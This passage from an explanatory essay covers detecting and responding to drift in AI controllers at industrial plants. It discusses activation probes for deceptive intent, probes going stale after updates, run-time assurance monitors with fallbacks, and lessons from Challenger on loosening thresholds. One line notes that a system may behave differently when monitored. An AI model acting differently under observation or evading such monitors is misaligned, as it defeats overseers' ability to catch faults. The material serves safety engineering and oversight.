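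Neither method would reliably catch faults like Anthropic's. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, 24 hourly prompts would have had only an 18% chance of reaching it at least once in a day. In 2026, Anthropic's direct connection for programmers was unaffected, so fixed prompts sent through it would not have revealed the problem.

A plant that holds its own copy of the model can check for altered weights more easily by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the original's. Fixed inputs are still worth running because they can reveal faults in chips or compilers that leave the file intact.

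### Activations and stated reasoning

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise a particular condition. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that recent work has used probes to detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

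Activations can also show drift in the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that tracks how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations towards known traits. They built it on four kinds of training data, and it distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three others. However, it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the model's answers became measurably worse, so it gave little extra warning. Parekh's CANARY, another method in the same review, may give more warning. Parekh claims that harmful material leaves no visible trace in the output when it makes up less than 7.5% of the training data, and CANARY looks for its effects in the model's internal states.

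These monitors track traits that researchers chose in advance, and an unexplained rise in wrong valve settings may not correspond to any of them. Engineers could instead measure how far the activations as a whole have moved from their baseline, but many such movements are harmless, just as many shifts in the inputs are.

Updates can also make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), researchers updated two language models in 12 ways, such as light fine-tuning or storing the weights with fewer digits, and left the probes trained on those models unchanged. Some probes went stale. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, repaired every stale probe that needed it in a targeted set of 216 combinations. This suggests the updates moved the information the probes relied on without erasing it.

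After an update, a probe can rank cases as well as before but miss more dangerous ones at the same alarm threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless cases and 4 for dangerous ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless cases and catches 95% of dangerous ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the ranking is unchanged, but the probe now catches only 75% of dangerous cases. The false alarm rate also falls to 0.04%, so operators could mistake the fault for an improvement.

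*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that fine-tuning aimed at safety disturbs this balance more than the same amount of general fine-tuning. A supplier could therefore weaken a plant's monitor with an update meant to make the component safer. The paper also cites a simulation in which drift reduced a toxicity classifier's accuracy to chance while its confidence stayed high. Operators should recheck the thresholds on labelled cases after every update.

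Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Engineers can read this text without special tools, and it may reveal a wrong assumption behind an answer that happened to be right. But the text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and many industrial controllers produce no such text. A system may also behave differently when people are monitoring it.

Stated reasoning can help detect changes even if nobody trusts its content. In the 2026 experiment with tied prompts, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used the first word of the reasoning to look for changes in some services that always reason before answering. They couldn't do this on two services where the provider hid the reasoning. A simple program that counted how much earlier reasoning remained in each request would also have detected Anthropic's deletion bug, because the count would have dropped at every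 turn after an idle hour.

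## What to do when a threshold is crossed

The four views disagree most when operators can only carry on or shut down. Most plants offer several steps in between, and the less disruptive ones need much less evidence. Under the cost-ratio rule, if missing a fault is twice as bad as stopping the component needlessly, operators should stop it when the chance of a fault is above 33%. Suppose that all the danger is in start-ups, which make up 2.5% of the component's work, and that needlessly taking start-ups away from it is a fortieth as bad as needlessly stopping it. Operators should then take start-ups away when the chance of a fault is above 1.2%.

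### Six steps from a note to a shutdown

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One odd result, such as 15 failures in a day | A few minutes | Nothing to reverse |
| Take more measurements | Several odd results, or an alarm on one chart | Time on a test machine | Return to the normal number of tests |
| Investigate | Fresh tests that confirm the change | Days or weeks of an engineer's time | Close the search and keep its records |
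| Restrict the component's tasks | A confirmed change in work where errors could hurt someone | Slower or poorer work on those tasks | Give the tasks back one at a time |
| Hand over to the fallback | Failures that spread, or a risk that nobody can show to be within the limit | Poorer control of the whole process | Run the component alongside the fallback, then switch back |
| Stop the process | No controller that operators can show to be safe, and a process that is safe at rest | All output, plus the risks of shutting down and restarting | Go through the full restart procedure |

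The NRC's leakage action levels stay within the first three steps, since none of them requires a reactor to change how it runs.

Operators can take the steps out of order. If 60 of the day's 2,000 tests fail, the failure rate is three times the safety limit, so operators should hand over to the fallback before looking for the cause.

### Two weeks at the plant

In the week of counts used earlier, the cumulative sum passed its threshold of 12 on day 7. The operators could respond like this:

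| Day | What they learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 failures | Record it |
| 5 | 17 failures, and the sum is halfway to its threshold | Replay 10,000 old cases, which give the same answers as before |
| 7 | The sum reaches 14 | Order 20,000 fresh tests |
| 8 | 138 failures, when a healthy component averages 100 | Begin an investigation and sort the failures by type |
| 9 | Start-ups account for 62 failures instead of the usual 22 | Move start-ups to the fallback |
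| 10–13 | The sensors, labels and test equipment all seem sound | Keep searching |
| 14 | The cause is still unknown, but other failures are steady | Keep the restriction and review it in a week |

The replay on day 5 suggests that the component itself has not changed, so the engineers should check the plant and the labels. On day 9 they can see that the extra failures are in start-ups. The 20,000 tests include about 500 start-ups, and the component now fails 12.4% of them, compared with 4.4% before. It fails 76 of the other tests, close to the usual 78.

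Suppose the fallback is slower at start-ups, which make up 2.5% of the work, and fails 6% of start-up tests, but keeps every safeguard switched on. If the fallback handles start-ups, the plant will have about six wrong settings a day, well below the safety limit of 11.

Supporters of the first three views could all accept this response because it includes a search for the cause, the estimated risk is within the limit, and the restriction causes little disruption. Someone who holds the fourth view would still object that an unexplained fault in start-ups may spread to ordinary work, and would want the fallback to run everything.

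If the fallback fails in 0.8% of ordinary cases, a full handover would double the number of wrong settings there to guard against a problem that hasn't appeared. One compromise is to test ordinary cases more heavily and agree now on the result that would trigger a full handover. That narrows the disagreement to the full handover, which the test results can help settle.

### How a fallback takes over

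Daily tests are too slow to catch an error that could cause an accident within seconds. Engineers guard against such errors with run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor continuously checks the AI controller and a backup controller takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two sets of controls.

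*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the mechanism doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it suits opaque systems. The backup can also be much simpler than the AI. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the AI's job.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second and the backup can slow the descent by 20 metres a second every second. The aircraft will lose another 100²/(2 × 20), or 250 metres, before it levels out, so the monitor has to switch at least 250 metres above the aircraft's minimum height.

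In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small version in which a neural network normally balances a pole on a motor-driven arm, with a simple controller as backup. They estimated the range of angles and speeds from which the simple controller could recover, then condensed it into an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of that range. A monitor checks the index every two milliseconds. When the index passes 1, the simple controller takes over until it falls below 0.1. In one test, the network lost control of the pole after a strong push, and the simple controller brought it back.

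A larger test used a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate whether a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state would return it to normal flight without breaking a limit. As the margin shrinks, their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

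λ is 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 if the backup needs full control. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the system kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

These flights tested the system with a human pilot, not a neural network. A system that failed one time in ten would have a 23% chance of passing 14 tests in a row, so confidence in the real system has to come mainly from the mathematics.

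A safety monitor also can't make a poor controller good. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned flight controller completed 7 of 36 missions without a safety shield and 20 with one. In a repeat, it completed 6 without the shield and 19 with it.

Run-time assurance makes slow drift less urgent, because the backup takes over regardless of what caused the dangerous command. But the monitor detects only the dangers that engineers have specified. An altitude limit is easy to specify, whereas a combination of valve settings that slowly damages a pipe may not be. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the neural network.

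### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Singletary and colleagues describe an automatic system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground by rolling the wings level and pulling up. Similarly, a patient who can't breathe unaided needs the ventilator to keep running when doctors stop trusting the AI that adjusts it. The doctors can switch the ventilator to fixed settings, or a nurse can squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a hand-operated bag. In both cases the last step in the table is unavailable, so the fallback has to be ready before anyone relies on the AI.

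Stopping can be dangerous on the ground too. Cofer describes a Collins Aerospace system in which a neural network uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The safety requirements include avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land. The monitor can therefore slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network more time to correct its estimate of the aircraft's position.

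To test the monitor, Cofer's team trained the network badly. For example, they trained it only on morning images and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and the aircraft stayed safe, but Cofer's slides don't give the number of runs or how often the monitor stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

### How corrections can add errors

Deming used a funnel to show that people can make a stable process worse by correcting it. The Deming Institute says he called this "tampering". Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target, and each marble rolls a little way at random. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* gives his four rules for aiming the funnel. The best is to leave it pointed at the target. A worse one is to move it after every drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.

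That second rule sounds sensible, but it doubles the variance. Let a be the funnel's aim, e the random roll and z the miss, all measured from the target. On drop k,

z(k) = a(k) + e(k)

The person then moves the funnel by −z(k), so the new aim is

a(k + 1) = a(k) − z(k) = −e(k)

and the next miss is

z(k + 1) = e(k + 1) − e(k)

If the rolls are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the miss is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because each marble carries the previous marble's random error as well as its own. The variance would be σ² if the funnel were left alone, so moving it makes the marbles scatter 41% more widely. An engineer who recalibrates a stable sensor every morning to cancel the previous day's average error will increase the scatter of its errors in the same way.

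Macgregor (1990) objects in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that these conditions are uncommon in continuous processes such as refining, where active control has worked very well for decades. If successive errors have a correlation of r, correction changes the variance from σ² to 2σ²(1 − r), which is a reduction when r is above 0.5. For example, a tank that is too hot now will probably still be too hot a minute later, so it makes sense to cool it. Operators should check whether yesterday's error predicts today's before they correct for it.

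### Too many alarms

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that operators had no system for suppressing unimportant alarms. They could read the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but nothing on the panel directly showed that the water was turning to steam. The commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures.

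The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for the process industries, collects targets from industrial standards and guidance:

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

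An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate allows for the about ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, act on it and see the reading recover.

Many plants have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the target of one alarm every ten minutes, another quarter had one to two, and about four in ten had more. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators had 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, and routinely ignored them.

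A plant with 300 drift charts and one false alarm a day is far below these rates, but the tolerable rate depends on how long each response takes. If an engineer takes two days to investigate each alarm, one false alarm a day keeps two engineers fully occupied. Checking each alarm first with 20,000 fresh tests, which wrongly confirms only 2% of false alarms, would cut this to one needless investigation every 50 days.

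### Why retraining can hide the fault

Retraining the component on recent data often lowers the failure rate without anyone finding the cause, so it can hide a fault that is getting worse. If a worn valve is causing the extra start-up failures, for example, the retrained component learns settings that compensate for the wear. Failures return to ten a day, and the operators lose their only sign that the valve is still wearing.

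In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a real case where the cause lay outside the model. A software update to mammography equipment changed the images slightly, and an AI for breast screening began recalling three times as many women for further checks. They suggest recalibrating the AI's decision threshold for each version of the equipment's software. A hospital that retrained the AI without discovering the update could have the same problem after the next one.

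Retraining also resets the baseline. If the fault is still growing while operators record the new baseline, they will treat that growth as normal. The retrained component may also make new kinds of errors, which the safety limit may not allow for.

The risk is greater if the component learns from its own past outputs. This resembles another of Deming's rules, where the person aims each drop at the spot where the last marble landed. The errors then add up, and after 100 drops the marbles typically land ten times as far from the target as with a fixed funnel.

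Retraining is reasonable when engineers know the cause and expect it to last, as with a permanent change of raw material. They should keep the old version and give it the same daily tests. Since the old version doesn't change, any further rise in its failures is evidence that the plant is still changing.

The FDA, the American medical regulator, encourages manufacturers to plan updates in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that these plans cover what the manufacturer may change, how it will check the result, and how it will undo an update that makes performance worse.

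### A proportionate response in medicine

Rotalinti and colleagues also propose a way to match the response to the drift. Their review, published in April 2026, reports the consensus of a working group at the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. It asks people to consider four things:

- Velocity is how fast the change happens and in which direction. A gradual drift might take five to ten years, and an abrupt one days or weeks. Even an unexpected improvement deserves a check.
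- Magnitude is the size of the change, such as the number of patients who would now get different treatment.
- Cause could be a change in the patients, in medical practice, in the measurements or in the labels.
- Impact includes harm to patients, unfairness to particular groups, and legal duties.

Responses are tied to two thresholds, one for warning and one for action. If a system that diagnoses patients or decides who is seen first drifts suddenly and by a large amount, the response might be to suspend it, investigate urgently and notify the authorities. If a screening tool drifts slowly and by a small amount, the response might be to monitor it more closely and recalibrate it at the next routine maintenance.

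This is close to the ladder in the running example, and it rightly treats a small change as potentially serious where the stakes are high. It is less help with unexplained drift. At the plant, the change is sudden and small, its cause is unknown, and its impact could be anything from trivial to fatal. The framework includes no method for weighing these against each other. It relies on experts to identify the most plausible causes, but the staff at Davis-Besse had plausible causes for everything they saw. Rotalinti and colleagues acknowledge that attributing drift to its causes is still an open problem. They also offer no evidence yet that hospitals using the framework make better decisions.

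### Returning to service

The conditions for giving a task back should be stricter than those for taking it away. With a single threshold, a system near the line would keep switching back and forth, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. Their simple controller takes over at an index of 1 but hands back control only when the index falls below 0.1. Similarly, an alarm flood starts above ten alarms but ends only below five.

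For the plant, the operators could write down four conditions before the first alarm:

1. Engineers have an explanation that has passed a test, or a physical safeguard makes the unexplained errors harmless.
2. The component passes enough fresh tests of the task it lost.
3. It runs alongside the fallback for a trial period, with the fallback in control, and engineers check every case where the two disagree.
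4. The operators record a new baseline and compare it with the original one as well as the latest.

Suppose the engineers find a worn valve on day 20 and replace it. If the valve was the cause, start-up failures should fall from 12.4% to about 4.4%. They run 1,700 start-up tests, which take nine days at 200 a day. If the component fails 85 or fewer, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the fallback's 6%. A component that is back to normal has about a 90% chance of passing.

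The second condition isn't enough without the first. A component that passes could still be failing almost 6% of start-ups, 1.6 percentage points more than it used to. That is about 160 extra wrong settings a year. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident when some safeguards are off, the extra settings alone would cause an accident about every 620 years, more often than the agreed limit of one every 1,000 years. So if replacing the valve makes no difference and nobody finds another cause, the component should handle start-ups again only if it uses the slower sequence, with every safeguard on.

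## Who sets the threshold and who may change it

Operators who write down their conditions for intervening before the first alarm can also rewrite them afterwards, and they are most tempted to when an alarm keeps sounding and nobody can find the cause. Suppose the failure rate of a plant's AI component rises from 0.5% to 0.7% of tests, a month's search finds no cause, and no accident follows. The plant manager makes 0.7% the new baseline. A year later the rate rises by another 40%, and she resets the baseline again. Neither decision looked reckless at the time, but the component now fails 0.98% of its tests, just inside the safety limit of 1%.

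She could learn almost nothing from a year without an accident. The plant would get through 99.9% of years without one if the extra failures in the first rise were ordinary, and 99.2% if they were the dangerous start-up kind.

NASA loosened a threshold in much the same way on the space shuttle, and the Challenger accident investigation documented in unusual detail how it happened.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

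The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Each of its two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, a primary ring and a backup behind it. On Challenger, the rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The acceptable amount of damage was originally none. These are the main steps by which it grew:

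| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Burns on the primary rings of two joints | Calculated that burns could not exceed 0.090 inches, showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and kept flying |
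| January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings and heat damage to a secondary ring, after the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and burns on the secondary ring | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

The ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, told the commission that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should also be suspect for the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had let a bad ring through at the nozzle joint. NASA had since doubled the test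 pressure there and already used the higher pressure on the joints between segments.

The stronger leak test may also have made the damage more common. It blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, through which hot gas could reach them. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights before the first increase in test pressure, 56% after it and 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew of this side effect but kept the higher pressure because it showed that the rings could seal.

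In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes reconstructing these decisions from NASA's records. She found that, launch after launch, engineers saw damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A safe flight then made that decision a precedent for the next one. She calls this the normalization of deviance. In control-chart terms, NASA was using a rolling baseline, because it compared each new burn with those it had already accepted.

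People inside the programme had trouble seeing the trend. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains that engineers found and fixed a separate local cause for each case, and that a sudden jump in damage would have been a much clearer warning. This explanation fits the early years better than the last year. By the commission's count, nine of the ten flights before Challenger had some damage or sign of heat on these joints. Vaughan argues that by then damage had become so frequent that people took it for granted.

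Senior managers saw less of the evidence than lower-level reviewers did. Vaughan writes that reviews began with thick packages of engineering charts at the lowest level, and that staff had cut these to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. In February 1985, managers at the top-level review heard that the damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring. NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring in December 1982, after tests showed that it could lose contact as pressure bent the joint.

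The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, objected to the idea that burned rings still had a safety margin. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, recounts Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has failed rather than shown a safety factor of three, because nobody designed the beam to crack.

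The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to Allinson, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Even if Feynman was right, the chance of 24 successful launches in a row was 79%.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was for unusually cold weather, and NASA asked Thiokol for a teleconference the evening before. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching. The company had tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

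Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, notes that the engineers lacked unambiguous hard data and that Thiokol's managers excluded them from the final decision.

Thiokol had argued before earlier flights that its boosters were safe to fly, but on the night before the Challenger launch its engineers had to show that they were unsafe. Vaughan, in a passage Allinson quotes from her book, accepts that the burden of proof moved. She says this happened because Thiokol had accepted the joints for years and so had to justify changing its mind. Allinson replies that the burden always rests on whoever wants to launch. Nobody can prove that a flight is certain to fail, so engineers who have to prove it will always lose. Both can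 be right, because Vaughan is explaining what people did and Allinson is saying what they should have done.

The flight record supported the engineers better than the managers recognised. The commission's table covers 15 flights with the stronger leak test on the joints between segments. Those joints had heat or burn marks on all four flights where they were below 65°F at launch, but on only two of the 11 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones about one time in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after the fact and because the last cold flight had launched only 16 days earlier, so its damage may not have been known.

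A temperature limit agreed in advance would have made the argument unnecessary. The joints had never flown below 53°F, and on Challenger they were at about 31°F. If NASA had required special approval for any launch colder than the last successful one, the managers would have had to produce evidence, which they didn't have, that the rings worked at 31°F.

### Was it a mistake or misconduct?

The commission blamed managers for a flawed decision and for failing to pass warnings up, but Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. The commission took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that a problem had gone through an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge every remaining risk before each launch.

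Allinson thinks this excuses too much. On his reading, Vaughan treats the launch as inevitable and the people who approved it as cogs in a machine. He argues that they could have broken a bad reporting rule, and points to senior managers' testimony that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, complained similarly about Vaughan's draft: "You make us sound like puppets."

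Meiksins is more sympathetic and finds Vaughan's argument that there was no deliberate wrongdoing mostly persuasive. But he says she often supports it by showing that people followed the rules, which tends to assume what she needs to prove, because people can follow rules to cover themselves. He adds that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried before January 1986 than the documents show.

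The two sides also differ on the facts. Allinson writes that the engineers unanimously opposed the launch. Vaughan counts 15 working engineers in the teleconference and says the commission called only the seven who opposed launching, leaving out those in favour. But she overstates at least one of her corrections. She accuses the commission of misreporting a 1977 memo as calling the design unacceptable, when the memo used that word for the option of making no change. The commission's chapter on the history of the joint reports the memo correctly.

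In her later work, Vaughan partly answers Allinson, though not by name. She accepts that training or punishing individuals is appropriate, but calls it incomplete because their successors will face the same pressures. Her best evidence is the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had for years accepted foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle. *System Effects* reports that the board investigating Columbia found the same organizational causes 17 years after Challenger. The board isn't an independent check on her theory, since she worked on its staff, but the resemblance between the two histories is hard to dismiss.

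An operator has reason to decide in advance who may change a threshold and how, whether Vaughan or Allinson is right about who was to blame. Vaughan's account implies that honest people who follow every rule can still loosen a threshold until it protects nobody, and Allinson's implies that managers under pressure will use whatever discretion the rules leave them.

### Settling authority before an alarm

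NASA set a figure for tolerable burns only after burns had occurred. Aviation and nuclear power set their limits in advance. ICAO sets alert limits before an aircraft begins its approach, and an American reactor's licence includes its leak limit. Many AI operators may have nothing comparable, since NIST found no settled practice for setting thresholds. A limit set in advance can still be wrong, as the leak limit at Davis-Besse was for a cracked nozzle, but other people can at least see when somebody changes it.

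The owner of a reactor can't raise its licensed leak limit without the NRC's approval, but NASA could waive its own rules. Once NASA stopped counting the backup ring as a backup, the shuttle's booster joint broke a requirement that such systems survive a failure. A senior official signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. When the Challenger commission's staff interviewed officials, one who had reviewed the waiver and a colleague said that NASA approved it so that the flight could go ahead. The man who signed it denied any connection.

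Operators can avoid that doubt by refusing to loosen a threshold while a deadline depends on it. At the plant, any engineer could tighten a threshold at once, but loosening one would wait for a yearly review and need approval from someone outside production. If the cumulative sum's threshold is 10 and should be 12, waiting a year means only about one extra false alarm, which takes two days of an engineer's time.

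The Challenger and Columbia accidents bear on whether the person who can stop a system should also be responsible for its output. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. He also imposed the launch constraint, then waived it for seven consecutive flights, counting Challenger's last. The commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. It recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created the office, but Vaughan reports that each centre's safety staff still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. After Columbia, the investigating board called for a technical authority with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

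Independence has drawbacks. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about problems only when engineers had already judged them serious. Someone who isn't responsible for production also has little reason to avoid needless stops. A plant could let its safety engineer restrict the component without anyone else's approval, but require both the engineer and the production manager to agree before it returns to full service. The engineer would need to see the daily test results rather than a monthly summary.

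Recording overrides is necessary, but it did not prevent the Challenger accident. NASA documented its waivers, yet the top two levels of management apparently didn't know that a launch constraint existed. The rules required Marshall to tell one of those levels. Two entries in the tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed, and other documents still described the booster joint as having a backup long after NASA had reclassified it.

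A more useful record would include a prediction whose failure could show that the override was wrong. For instance, the plant manager might keep using the component for start-ups because she expects no more than 14 failures a day and none in emergency tests. The permission would lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either expectation failed. The record would also show how many times she had renewed the permission. If NASA's acceptance of burned rings had depended on the 0.090-inch maximum in this way, the ring that lost 0.171 inches would have ended that acceptance for every joint that relied on the same analysis.

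The people exposed to the risk may know least about it. The head of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal", and Allinson considers it unforgivable that nobody told the crew. Other industries let outsiders see more. NRC inspectors calculate a reactor's baseline leak rate themselves, and the operator of EGNOS publishes the system's performance every year. By contrast, OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to end a pause.

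### Disputes that engineering cannot settle

Thiokol's engineers knew how a cold ring might fail, so they could test their concern on a bench. Engineers worried about an opaque controller may have no mechanism to test. They can run an old version beside the new one and compare the failures. But while Thiokol tried to calculate the worst case for its rings, they can't calculate the worst error the network could make. Two engineers might agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the next failure will be harmless.

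When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Who carries that burden then matters more than the evidence, so people will fight over it if they haven't settled it beforehand. The operators could agree, for example, that if a confirmed change in how the system does dangerous work has no tested explanation after 14 days, the fallback will keep doing that work until someone produces one. The production manager could still object that the restriction was too costly, but could not win simply because the safety engineer had failed to prove danger.

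A demand for hard numbers can also favour whoever wants to carry on. Vaughan describes an engineering culture that valued quantitative methods over intuition. On the night before the launch, this weakened the position of the people who turned out to be right. A technician who thinks the valves have started moving oddly has only a hunch, and the plant would seldom run if every hunch shut it down. But a hunch can justify ordering 20,000 new tests, which may supply the missing numbers before anyone has to argue about a shutdown.

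### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to monitor those systems after sale. Providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must follow a monitoring plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. The article does not set a numerical alarm threshold or require the provider to set one.

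Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare accuracy levels in the instructions. The provider chooses these figures. If it declared that the plant's component was 99% accurate, a rise in failures from 0.5% to 0.7% would not contradict the declaration. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but sets no numerical trigger.

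These duties are not yet in force for most operators. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A private chemical plant's controller might fall into neither category.

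American medical device law gives a regulator more say over changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates it intends to make. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include acceptance criteria that each update must meet. The manufacturer proposes the thresholds, and the FDA decides whether to authorise them as part of the plan. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new application, but it generally needs further review to change the plan itself.

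This keeps a manufacturer from lowering its standard after seeing a disappointing result. But the plans are optional, and they cover changes the manufacturer makes on purpose. A device that gets worse because a hospital buys a new scanner hasn't had an update, so the manufacturer may never apply the acceptance criteria unless it has also committed to monitoring.

CISA and its partner agencies address the plant's situation most directly. In voluntary guidance, they recommend that operators set thresholds for safe behaviour and for switching to a non-AI system, but they suggest no values.

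None of these rules would necessarily stop a company from raising its alarm threshold after an inconvenient alarm. Under the EU's Act, a provider whose monitoring plan included the threshold would have to update its documentation, which authorities can ask to see. An American device maker would need the FDA's agreement only if the threshold were part of what the agency had authorised. A plant that follows CISA's guidance could make the change without telling anyone outside the company, unless another law or its licence required it to.
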